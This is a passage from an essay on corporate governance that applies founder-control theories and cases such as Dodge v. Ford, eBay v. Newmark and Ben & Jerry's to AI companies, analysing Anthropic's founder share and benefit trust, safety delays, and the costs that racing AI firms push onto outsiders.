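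In *Control Matters*, Pacces (2009) goes further than Goshen and Hamdani and argues for protecting some of the founder's private satisfaction too. He separates private benefits of control into three kinds. Diversionary benefits are stealing, and distortionary benefits are shirking or spending the company's money on perks. Idiosyncratic benefits are the founder's psychological reward for building something whose value outsiders can't yet see. He thinks idiosyncratic benefits initially do other shareholders no harm, and that some founders would never start a company without them.

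Pacces gives the example of a former bicycle racer whose company develops wheels and tires that make a bike 10% faster. All the shareholders receive the profits in proportion to their stakes. She also supplies a racing team that beats everyone else, which pleases her more than the extra sales do. Pacces values her pleasure at half the company's stock market value, so if the company is worth $100m, her pleasure is worth $50m to her.

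A Dutch manufacturer then offers to buy the company and adapt the invention to make ordinary cycling less tiring, which would double the company's value to $200m. If the founder could be removed without compensation, people like her would have less reason to start companies. Pacces would let her refuse to sell until the buyer pays for what she is giving up. The buyer can pay her $50m for her lost pleasure and divide the remaining $50m of the gain with the other shareholders, so the sale goes ahead.

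A founder who takes pride in having built AI without hurting anyone seems to have a benefit of this kind. On Pacces's account, we could protect her pride without pretending it was a financial return.

The other argument for protecting the founder is that shareholders may want more than money. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) starts from Milton Friedman's claim that companies should generally make as much money as they can within the rules of society, and leave good works to individuals. Hart and Zingales accept this for charity, since shareholders can donate their own dividends. But some harms are inseparable from how a company makes money. Someone who dislikes pollution might pay $100 to prevent $120 of pollution damage, and they see no reason why he shouldn't want a company he owns to do the same.

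A dangerous AI model is a good example of an inseparable harm. If the company releases it early and pays out the extra $2bn, the shareholders can't use the money to undo a disaster.

In their model, each shareholder gives some weight to the harm his company does to others. A weight of zero means he ignores it, and a weight of one means he counts a stranger's dollar like his own. He supports the cleaner choice if

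weight > profit given up ÷ harm avoided.

Suppose a company can make $150 while causing $60 of pollution, or $100 while causing none. The clean choice gives up $50 to avoid $60 of harm, so a shareholder votes for it only if the weight he puts on harm to others is above five-sixths. In the last row of the table above, the delay gives up $1.2bn to spare outsiders $7.2bn. A shareholder who accepted the founder's estimate would support the delay with a weight of just over one-sixth, which doesn't require unusual altruism.

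If he shared the investors' estimate instead, the delay would give up $1.9bn to spare outsiders $900m, and even a shareholder with a weight of one would vote against it. So decent shareholders could block a delay that they would have supported if they had seen what the founder sees. Giving her control would then serve their values despite their mistaken estimate of the risk. This is the best argument for extending the theory to the third plan, but it works only if her estimate is right.

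Hart and Zingales also explain why such a founder might need special votes. Suppose the same company is worth $100 if it stays clean and $150 if it doesn't. A bidder offers $120 and announces that anyone who refuses will have to sell later for $110. Each small shareholder knows that his own decision won't determine whether the bid succeeds, so he takes the $120, even if he would have voted to keep the company clean. Nobody has a reason to buy a dirty company and clean it up, since that would mean paying $150 for a company and making it worth $100. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift". Changes in American law have made this kind of bid much harder, but Hart and Zingales still list dual-class shares among the ways a founder could keep her company clean.

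### What the founder would be free to spend

Relying on Pacces is a problem because the bicycle founder's pleasure costs the other shareholders nothing until a better offer arrives, while the AI founder who delays her model costs them $1.2bn at once. Paying the AI founder to leave doesn't solve the problem. The Dutch buyer can fully compensate the bicycle founder because the pleasure was hers. But an AI company's buyer could pay the founder for her lost pride and release the model the next day, without compensating the people she was protecting.

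Hart and Zingales want shareholders to vote on the broad outlines of company policy rather than leave the decision to the founder, because the shareholders' values are the ones that should count. If a founder with a weight of one overrides investors with a weight of zero, she is not serving their welfare, however admirable she is. Hart and Zingales also worry that executives could pass off self-interest as ethics.

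Voting suits their main example better than it suits AI. They say that whether Walmart should sell high-capacity gun magazines is a matter of preference, not managerial expertise. Deciding whether a model needs another six weeks of safety work involves both. Shareholders can say how much they care about strangers, but they can't find out by voting whether the risk is 2% or 10%. This is a reason to give the decision to someone who knows more, though not necessarily to someone whom nobody can remove.

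A wider definition would also remove the limit on what the founder may spend. In the first example, even she would pay no more than $2.4bn for the delay if she were protecting the company's value. To protect the public from $100bn of harm, she would pay up to $8bn, most of a $10bn company. If she thinks everyone might die, almost any sacrifice of the shareholders' money looks justified. A founder who thinks humanity's survival depends on her winning the race could use the same arithmetic to justify spending everything on speed.

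She might still be right to delay. Investors might have agreed to such sacrifices when they bought their shares, and lawmakers might want to protect the public whatever investors agreed to. But those would be different reasons for protecting her that need separate evidence.

Courts may rarely reach this distinction. Hart and Zingales note that the business judgment rule shields directors from most lawsuits unless they enrich themselves or openly say that they aren't maximizing value. In their example, Martin Shkreli, whose drug company raised the price of a medicine fifty-fold, claimed that the law obliged him to do it for his shareholders. They reply that he could safely have refused by arguing that the increase would do disastrous damage to the company's reputation. An AI founder can nearly always find a similar business reason for a delay, so it is important to know whether she believes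 it.

### When nothing happens

Ford's customers could test his plan by choosing whether to buy his cars. If a founder delays a model to prevent a disaster and none occurs, that doesn't show whether the delay was needed, because her investors expected no disaster even without it.

Suppose an observer initially thinks the founder's estimate and the investors' estimate are equally likely to be right. The table shows how confident he should be in the founder's estimate after each outcome, based on the earlier figures for the late product and the delayed model.

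| Outcome | Chance if the founder is right | Chance if the investors are right | Observer's new confidence in the founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product succeeds | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| Product fails | 70% | 95% | 42% |
| No disaster after the delay | 98% | 99% | 49.7% |
| Disaster after the delay | 2% | 1% | 67% |

A successful product is strong evidence for the founder who believed in it, but a year without disaster after a delay is almost no evidence. The surest way to learn whether the founder is too cautious is to take the risks she wants to avoid. If each model was a separate risk with the same odds, ten delays with no disasters would lower the observer's confidence only to about 47%, while ten releases without delay or disaster would lower it to about 30%.

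An insincere founder can take advantage of this. If her product is late because she managed the project badly or can't get enough computer chips, or if she enjoys being asked to testify before lawmakers, she can say she is holding the model back for safety. If nothing happens, she can claim to have prevented a disaster, and even a careful observer will find it hard to contradict her.

Some evidence about catastrophic risk is available before any catastrophe happens. Outside experts can check whether a company did the safety work it promised and whether the model misbehaves less afterwards. Investigators could also study the Hugging Face attack, which Amodei says helped persuade him to call for a slowdown, along with the speed at which AI had begun to help build better AI. Such evidence can show that a danger exists and that a company is working on it, but it can't easily show whether the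 chance of a disaster fell by eight percentage points or by one.

### What Anthropic's conduct shows

Another way to test the founder's sincerity is to look at what she gives up. If a delay costs the company $2bn and brings her fame worth $50m to her, her incentive depends on how much of the company she owns. With a 10% stake, she bears $200m of the cost, so fame alone isn't a good enough reason to delay. With a 1% stake, she bears $20m, and fame is reason enough. Her conduct is therefore better evidence of sincerity when a founder who was pretending would lose more from it than she gained.

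In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs the safeguards it applies as its models become more powerful. The new version dropped a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This looks bad for a company that asks investors to tolerate costly caution, but a founder might sincerely do the same if they thought that pausing alone would hand the lead to someone less careful.

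That month, by Amodei's account, Anthropic also began one of the delays that set it back most. He wrote in October that it had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. So the company weakened its promise to pause at about the time it began this long delay. If he describes the loss accurately, the delay is better evidence of what its founders care about than the weakened promise is.

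In August Anthropic reported that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Its own models had been involved in incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less severe. Another incident could have driven customers away, so the company also had business reasons to pause.

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" the following month. He wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit", and he proposed three steps. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and slowing down depended mostly on others.

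The essay is weak evidence of willingness to sacrifice, because Amodei himself says developers need not lose their commercial advantage in a coordinated slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in everyone slowing down together. But a sincere founder would also want an agreement, and could have written the same essay, because a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a more dangerous competitor. Hart and Zingales raise this problem for polluters and leave it unsolved.

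The promise about evaluators is more informative. They would have access much like an employee's and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely unflattering, Infobae reports. This arrangement would do the company serious harm only if it weren't doing what it says. That makes it a good test of whether Anthropic follows its own safety rules, but not of whether the founders expect those rules to make money.

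On November 30, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would continue if the work wasn't satisfactory by January. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also barred each new frontier model from helping to develop more capable ones for its first 14 days, except for safety work.

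Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when training starts. It also found that the company's October filing had listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. This makes the announcement less surprising but the delay more believable, since a false statement in such a filing can have legal consequences. According to the filing, the delay was to protect the model's weights from theft, a reason any shareholder could have.

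Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. But index funds had to buy the shares that day because the company was joining a major stock index, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought about the delay. If they did think it made the company more valuable, the delay was not much of a sacrifice, and perhaps not idiosyncratic.

Some critics think the talk of slowing down is commercially motivated. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the common readings of Amodei's essay. This commercial reading helps the founders' claim under Goshen and Hamdani's theory. If they slowed down because they sincerely expected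 it to make the company more money, they were pursuing a business vision, even if they weren't candid about their motive.

In his November essay, Amodei defended Anthropic by writing that it had "at many points" given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes it has little choice. If Anthropic expected to earn the money back later through trust or safety, those decisions could still be part of a business vision. If it didn't, they are good evidence both that its founders meant what they said about the danger and that they were spending shareholders' money on something other than returns.

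## Did investors agree to a mission that can lower profits?

Goshen and Hamdani's theory doesn't cover a founder who spends shareholders' money on protecting strangers, but the law might still protect her if the shareholders agreed to it. The Dodge brothers' lawsuit against Henry Ford tested what a founder could do without that agreement.

### What ordinary company law allows

John and Horace Dodge owned 10% of the Ford Motor Company, and Henry Ford owned 58%. Between 1911 and 1915 the company paid $41m in special dividends. Ford stopped these dividends in 1916, when the company had more than $50m in cash. He cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, although he could sell every car he made at the old price, and planned a huge new plant on the River Rouge. He said he wanted to employ more men and spread the benefits of his industrial system to as many people as possible.

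In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit, and that directors may not run it mainly to benefit other people. The court made the company pay a $19.3m dividend out of cash it didn't need, and Ford received about $11.2m of that. But the judges, who said they were not business experts, let Ford build a new plant and set his own prices.

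Ford may have hurt his case by presenting the price cut as generosity when he could have defended it as a way to sell more cars. He may also have wanted to cut off money to the Dodges, who were using their dividends to help fund their own car company. Later in 1919 Ford bought out all the other shareholders, so none remained to sue him.

Delaware's best-known case on the subject is about craigslist, a website for classified ads that charged for almost nothing except some job and apartment listings. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, James Buckmaster, owned most of the shares. In 2004 eBay, the auction site, paid $32m for 28.4% of the company. Three years later eBay launched a competing site in the United States, and the two men, who controlled the craigslist board, took three steps against it:

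- They adopted a shareholder rights plan, or "poison pill". If eBay bought more shares, or anyone else built up a 15% stake, the other shareholders could buy new shares for almost nothing.
- They offered one new share for every five to any shareholder who gave craigslist first refusal on a later sale. eBay declined, and its stake fell to 24.9%.
- They staggered the elections to the three-person board, so that eBay no longer had enough votes to choose a director.

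In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the two men told Delaware's Court of Chancery that the rights plan would protect craigslist's culture of public service after they died. Chancellor William Chandler accepted that they cared little about profit, but also found that they had wanted to punish eBay for competing. He held that they could not justify the plan by a policy of deliberately not maximizing the company's value for stockholders, because they had chosen a for-profit corporation and taken eBay's money. He canceled the rights plan and the share issue but let the staggered board stand, so eBay still lost its seat. Nobody asked him to make craigslist charge for its ads.

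The rights plan failed partly because Delaware courts review poison pills more strictly than everyday business decisions such as pricing. Directors who adopt defenses against a shareholder or a bidder must show that they reasonably saw a threat to the company and responded in proportion. The business judgment rule doesn't require them to show this for everyday decisions. Chandler wrote that under that rule he would not question a rational judgment that higher wages or a particular culture would eventually help stockholders.

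An Illinois court gave a controller even more discretion in *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968). Philip Wrigley, who owned about 80% of the Chicago Cubs, refused to install lights at the team's stadium, although every other major-league team played night games. A minority shareholder sued, alleging that this was losing the Cubs money and that Wrigley refused because he thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the neighbors. The court dismissed the case, reasoning that a decline in the neighborhood might eventually hurt the team.

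The position of a founder who delays an AI model is much like Wrigley's. She is fairly safe as long as she has no conflict of interest and somebody can think of a business reason for the delay. If she adopts a poison pill so that no future owner can release models faster, her position is closer to Newmark's, and she will need a reason that a judge accepts. Zuckerberg and Musk work within roughly these limits, since Meta and SpaceX are ordinary corporations, but they have little need for a poison pill because nobody can take over either company without its founder's votes.

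### A company with more than one purpose

In 2013 Delaware created the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that names a public benefit in its charter. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. Anthropic's public benefit is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

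The statute doesn't say how much weight each interest gets. Directors satisfy it if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest, and don't make a decision that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. This is close to the business judgment rule, except that directors can give their real reason. In the earlier example of a delay that cost shareholders $1.2bn and spared outsiders $7.2bn of expected harm, the founder of an ordinary company would have to justify the delay by citing reputation or customers, while the founder of a public benefit corporation could say that she was protecting the public.

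Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. They need to hold 2% of the shares between them or, at a listed company, shares worth $2m if that is less. At $95 a share, $2m buys about 21,000 Anthropic shares, which is nothing for a large fund and a lot for most other people. The public can't sue at all under this statute. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, quote its provision that directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. (Someone whom a product actually injures may have other claims.)

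The mission's intended beneficiaries therefore have to rely on shareholders to enforce it, and shareholders seldom have a reason to sue a company for making too much money. The company must report to shareholders at least every two years on how it is promoting the mission, but the statute doesn't require an outside audit. So the law lets directors sacrifice profit, but hardly anyone can make them do it. A founder who wants to race other AI companies could also comply by arguing that humanity will be better off if her company wins.

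OpenAI's operating company is also a public benefit corporation, but its charter contains a stricter rule that Anthropic's lacks. According to Fried and Reiter, the company's directors must ignore shareholders' interests altogether when they decide matters of safety and security.

The form isn't permanent either. Since 2020, Delaware has let a public benefit corporation become an ordinary one if the board proposes the change and shareholders approve it by a simple majority of the votes, unless the charter requires more. A founder who controls the votes can therefore block the change, and could also approve it if the board proposes it.

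### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic calls its structure novel. Its co-founders hold 50.1% of the general votes through a single Class F share, which belongs to Founder LLC and carries no claim on profits. They also own ordinary shares, but according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the company told buyers that the founders' votes will not shrink, whatever happens to their economic stake. They can't lose control when the company issues new shares, unlike the bank's controlling shareholder in Goshen and Hamdani's example.

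Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four can decide how to use the Class F share, as Protos points out. Goshen and Hamdani wrote about one entrepreneur with one plan, but Anthropic's arrangement does not protect even Dario Amodei if four of the other founders disagree with him.

The board has seven seats. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that holders of Class F and ordinary public shares would elect three directors, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. With 50.1% of those votes, the founders can fill all three seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors. The trust is meant to have five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve.

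| Power | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Winning a general shareholder vote | Any four of the seven founders |
| Filling three board seats | The same four founders |
| Filling or emptying four board seats | The trust |
| Replacing the chief executive | Any four of the seven directors |
| Suing over the balance of interests | Shareholders with at least $2m of shares |

The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but the four directors it elects could. The arrangement therefore protects the founders from public shareholders and hostile bidders, but not from the trust.

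Suppose the founders want to hold back a model for six months, and the trust's directors think this would cost shareholders too much. Those directors have to weigh profits as well as the mission, so they could decide in good faith, by four votes to three, to release it, and could replace Amodei if he refused. They could also stop a founder from releasing a model too soon. The trust protects its directors' view of the right balance between the mission and profits, which may not match the founders' vision.

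The trust may be less of a threat to the founders than the table suggests. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and Daniela Amodei was one of the four directors appointed by the trust as recently as April 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger called thezvi in the previous section, thinks in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. If so, it is more likely to step in when a founder mistreats people or breaks rules than when a founder builds AI too fast.

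The founders' special votes could end. A founder leaves Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being dismissed for "cause". The Straits Times doesn't list dismissal without cause among the grounds. If fewer than three members remain for 90 days in a row, the company takes back the Class F share for nothing after a further 450 days, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Public shareholders would then control the general vote, but the trust could still fill most of the board. This may take a very long time, because a founder's successor also counts as a member. No set date or stake size ends the arrangement by itself, and whether such a sunset is strict enough depends on how the effects of founder control change over time.

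### What the buyers agreed to

eBay knew what kind of company craigslist was when it bought its shares, and Chandler still didn't treat that knowledge as agreement to the rights plan. Anthropic's buyers would find it harder to complain. The company chose a legal form that permits sacrifices, and described it on the first page of its filing. It told them that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", and that it might delay or abandon opportunities. It also said that they could not swing a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

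Buyers who know all this can offer less, as the investors did in the setback example. Suppose a share would be worth $100 if the company pursued only profit. Buyers think there is a one-in-ten chance that the founders will sacrifice half the company's value for the mission, and they expect no loss otherwise. The expected loss is $5 a share, so they pay $95.

The discount is fair only if buyers judge the chance correctly, but founders know more about their own intentions than buyers do. If buyers put the chance at one in a hundred, they will pay $99.50 a share. If the founders knew it was really one in ten, they would have overcharged buyers by $4.50 a share.

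There is a serious worry that Anthropic's filing understated how much profit its mission could cost investors. Mowshowitz reads the filing as an attempt to sound like a normal company, which plays down both the danger of AI and the founders' willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, a buyer who relied on it would have asked for too small a discount on the shares. That buyer could fairly say that he had agreed to some caution, but not to a sacrifice as large as the founders had privately considered.

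Nobody can say how large the discount for the mission was. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the public benefit status could make some investors mark the shares down. In November, Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its earlier range of $70 to $78, and sold about 980 million of them instead of 825 million, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Morningstar estimated a fair value of $92, while Melius Research set a two-year target of $155. A discount of a few dollars can't be detected when analysts' estimates differ this much.

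Strong demand may mean that buyers admired the mission, didn't believe it would cost them anything, or thought caution would pay for itself. Buyers who expected no loss still agreed to give the founders the power to sacrifice profits, but they got little discount for it, so the argument that the price compensated them is weaker.

Index funds further weaken the claim that investors agreed to the mission. A fund that tracks an index has to hold the companies in it, whatever the manager thinks of their founders. Anthropic could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days, in addition to the index it joined on November 30. Many people with savings in these funds will never have heard of the Class F share.

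People who save through index funds do have some protection, because the funds pay the market price. If other investors have insisted on a discount for the mission, the fund gets it too. But when many funds must buy at once, they can push the price up and lose part of that discount. Savers can also leave an index fund, though someone whose pension plan offers only a few funds may have little choice. I would say these savers have at most accepted a price, not agreed with the founders about AI.

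People who invested before the listing have a different complaint. They bought their shares before the founders' Class F share existed. Anthropic created it just before going public. Creating a new class of common stock normally takes a shareholder vote, so a majority presumably agreed, but a majority vote also binds shareholders who would have refused. Goshen and Hamdani object when a controller changes the voting terms after others have paid. These investors also had good reasons to accept the change. The company's valuation rose from $380bn in February 2026 to about $1.1tn at the offer price in November, and a listing let them sell.

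The mission is also vague enough that buyers who wanted caution and buyers who wanted speed could both find support for their view in the filing. Anthropic told buyers that it had chosen not to build image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety, and anyone who bought the shares accepted that choice. But Mowshowitz also takes the filing to mean that the core business plan is to have AI help build better AI, that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this, and that it won't slow down alone.

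A defender of the founders could reply that investors agreed to who would make the decisions, even if they didn't agree to each decision. Investors also defer to the founder in Goshen and Hamdani's bargain, but there both sides at least share the goal of making money. "The long-term benefit of humanity" gives them no common measure of success. The claim that investors agreed is most convincing for sacrifices that a careful reader of the filing could have expected and priced, such as a delay for safety work. It is much less convincing when someone in charge reinterprets the mission years later.

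### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

The ice cream company Ben & Jerry's had this problem. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield started it in 1978 and kept control through dual-class shares after it went public. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to let Ben & Jerry's have its own board. Independent directors, who chose their own successors, controlled the board and could overrule Unilever to protect the company's "social mission" and the integrity of its brand. Unilever kept control of finance and operations.

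Fried and Reiter call such people self-appointed mission guardians, because they can override investors and answer to nobody else. For about two decades, the guardians and Unilever settled disagreements privately. In July 2021, the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel.

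Some customers boycotted Unilever, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and the two boards went to court. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. Other things were happening to Unilever at the time, so the guardians may not have caused all of that loss. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream forever. Fried and Reiter call this result "double trouble", because investors were hurt and the opposite of what the guardians wanted came about.

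They see the same pattern at OpenAI. In 2023, the nonprofit's directors tried to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, apparently at least partly out of concern for the mission. Employees threatened to leave together for Microsoft. Altman returned, all but one of the original directors left the board, and some of the most safety-minded researchers later left for ventures that could compete with OpenAI.

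Two failures are not many to generalize from, and Fried and Reiter don't claim that guardians always fail. Fried has also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Still, Ben & Jerry's is a warning about consent. Unilever had good lawyers and agreed to the social mission in writing, but nobody in 2000 seems to have imagined it would lead to a fight over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. A buyer of Anthropic shares can hardly foresee how the trustees will interpret "the long-term benefit of humanity" in 2046.

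The more common criticism of guardians is that they do too little, because the company needs investors' money. Anthropic had $131.8bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and has committed to about $895.4bn of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Adding the roughly $105bn from the listing and a private share sale brings its funds to only a little more than a quarter of those commitments. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or new shareholders, so a founder who gave up too much revenue would soon depend on investors who could refuse to provide more money.

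### Can investors still remove the trust?

Before the listing, Anthropic's investors also had a more direct remedy. Advisers to the trust explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of stockholders could change its terms without the trustees' consent. They called this a failsafe and said the required majority would grow over time as the technology became more powerful. Fried and Reiter call it a kill switch. They think it may help explain why Anthropic has avoided a disaster like the one at Ben & Jerry's, though they accept that it makes the trustees less able to defend the mission.

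Anthropic never published the size of that majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an October post on the forum LessWrong, examines the charter in force shortly before the listing and finds no provision that let other shareholders override the trust. It concludes that any such provision must be in the private trust agreement.

Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing suggests that some form of override has survived. He writes that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees". Employees are due to receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters and no claim on profits. Overruling the trust may be one of those matters. His remark doesn't establish what majority they would need, or whether outside shareholders have a part.

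Even if the old kill switch clause still exists unchanged, public shareholders may be unable to use it. If it counts general votes, they hold only 49.9% and can't reach any supermajority without the founders. If it counts only shares with a claim on profits, the founders hold far fewer of them, and outside investors might succeed. Fried and Reiter told investors in May that the kill switch substantially reduced their risk. Since the listing, that is true only if the clause counts shares with a claim on profits.

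If Mowshowitz is right, the founders are also safer from the trust than its four board seats suggest. They would need the employees' support, and employees paid in shares have their own reasons to dislike giving up large profits for the mission. At OpenAI in 2023, Altman got his job back because employees threatened to leave.

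## Who pays if a racing founder is wrong?

An investor who distrusts a founder can refuse to buy her shares or offer less for them, but the people her AI system might harm can't do either. This matters most when her vision is to race, meaning to build advanced AI as fast as possible because she believes being first is worth the risk. Goshen and Hamdani's theory covers that founder more easily than a cautious one.

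### Why racing counts as a business vision

Mark Zuckerberg described such a vision in a September 2025 interview. He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but that "the risk is higher on the other side" (Fortune, 2025). If superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people, became possible in three years and Meta had planned for five, he argued, Meta would be badly placed to profit from what he expected to be the most important technology in history for new products and "value creation". Meta had recently committed at least $600bn to American data centers and infrastructure through 2028, according to a second Fortune article (2025).

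Zuckerberg's plan fits the definition of idiosyncratic vision well. He seems to believe in it, and nobody could check in 2025 whether superintelligence would arrive in 2028 or 2030. He expected unusually high returns, which would be split equally among all Meta shares. A founder who holds back a model to protect strangers doesn't have such returns to share with investors.

An example with invented figures shows why Zuckerberg might need his votes. Suppose building early earns Meta $1tn if superintelligence arrives early and loses it $200bn if it arrives late. A founder who puts the chance of an early arrival at 30% expects a gain of $160bn, while investors who put it at 10% expect a loss of $80bn. This has the same structure as the setback example, but with larger sums. If the founder is wrong, the shareholders pay, but they bought shares with less voting power, and some bought them after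 Meta's spending on the metaverse had shown what he might do with their money.

Zuckerberg argued for speed in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), writing that even a two-month advantage was "incredibly valuable" because competitors copy innovations within months and people always want the best model. He warned that any policy that slowed American releases, "even by a month", could put America's lead at risk. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing.

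In September, after Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, Zuckerberg replied that each company could make its own models safe. Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* that Zuckerberg expected trust and alignment (getting AI systems to do what their users want) to become the capabilities that set products apart. So he has a business argument for safety as well as for speed.

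Elon Musk's reasons for starting xAI fit the theory less well. In March 2023, the month he set up the company, he signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. When he introduced xAI that July, he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that a pause seemed unrealistic, so he would try to build it well himself. That is a reason to join a race, not a forecast of profit. But if he also expected xAI to beat the market, the theory would cover his plan whatever his other aims.

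Musk added a more personal reason in July 2025, when he presented a new version of xAI's model, Grok. He thought superhuman AI would most likely be good for humanity, but said that even if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. This is a purely private benefit, because a company can't distribute the satisfaction of its founder's curiosity to shareholders.

### A race in numbers

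Goshen and Hamdani argue that a controlling founder can create value "for controlling and minority shareholders alike". This claim concerns only the company's owners. A broader claim would be that the law should leave bold founders alone because everybody gains from them. That is close to the truth for the shoe store, since everyone who would lose if it failed chose to deal with the owner and could have asked for better terms.

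Suppose racing would earn an AI company an extra $50bn but might cause a catastrophe that costs the world $10tn. The company is worth $1tn, so it can't lose more than that, and other people would bear the remaining $9tn. Assume for now that there is no risk of catastrophe if the company doesn't race.

| Chance of catastrophe | Result for the company | Result for everyone else | Result for society |
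|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $49bn gain | $9bn loss | $40bn gain |
| 2% | $30bn gain | $180bn loss | $150bn loss |
| 10% | $50bn loss | $900bn loss | $950bn loss |

Racing benefits the company as long as the chance of a catastrophe is below 5%, but it benefits society only if that chance is below 0.5%.

In the earlier examples, the founder and her investors wanted different things because they disagreed about a probability, but here they can agree completely. A shareholder who accepts that the chance is 2% still expects racing to make his shares more valuable, so he will vote for it, and transferring control from the founder to him would not stop the race.

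Goshen and Hamdani use a sole owner as a benchmark for how much freedom a controlling founder should have. A sole owner who cared only about her return would race too, because she would expect to keep the whole $30bn.

A shareholder who cares about other people might vote against racing. Under Hart and Zingales's formula, he would compare the $30bn that shareholders give up with the $180bn of harm that outsiders avoid, and he would vote to hold back if he put a weight of more than one-sixth on harm to others. A founder who felt the same way would also hold back, but she would be giving up her shareholders' money for strangers, and the theory doesn't protect that choice.

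It might seem that the founder and her shareholders have enough reason to be careful because they live in the same world as everyone else. But if the $9tn loss fell evenly on 8 billion people, it would come to $1,125 each, and a 2% chance of losing $1,125 costs a person $22.50 on average. A founder who owns a tenth of the company expects to make $3bn from racing. (Investors with a slice of the whole market have more to lose outside the company, which may make them vote differently.)

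The objection is much stronger when the catastrophe could kill people. A founder who fears for her children's lives is unlikely to weigh them against $3bn. But she would be thinking of her own family, and would give the other 8 billion people less weight than their share of the harm.

The example could understate the value of racing because it leaves out the benefits to customers. If patients got new medicines sooner and firms got better software, people outside the company might gain more than $150bn, and then racing would be worth a 2% risk. But the example could also overstate the value of racing. On Zuckerberg's account, the leading company wins customers who would otherwise have used a competitor's model a couple of months later. If $40bn of the $50bn came at competitors' expense, society would gain only $10bn from the race, and the highest risk at which racing is worthwhile for society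 would fall from 0.5% to 0.1%.

### Harm the company can't pay for

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. This is useful because someone can buy a few shares without checking whether the other owners could pay the company's debts. But it limits the owners' losses without limiting their gains, so they may want the company to take a gamble that is bad on average.

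Lenders know this problem well. Suppose a company has $100m, of which $80m came from lenders and $20m from its owner. She can keep the money safe or put it into a project that is equally likely to turn it into $180m or nothing. The project loses $10m on average. But if it succeeds, she repays the $80m and keeps $100m, so on average the project raises the value of her stake from $20m to $50m and cuts the value of the lenders' loan from $80m to $40m.

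Goshen and Hamdani count this kind of gamble among the agency costs of debt. They note that lenders can charge more interest to protect themselves, or use the loan agreement to limit how much the company borrows or which assets it sells. Lenders may also take control if the company doesn't pay on time.

A family on another continent can't negotiate with an AI company about how fast it trains its next model. In the racing example, the company needs outsiders to bear a risk that costs them $180bn on average, and it pays them nothing. The investors in the setback example bore a risk that cost them $18m, and they got $18m off the price. Goshen and Hamdani base the founder's protection on the investors' consent, which can cover the investors' own losses but not losses to people who were never part of the deal.

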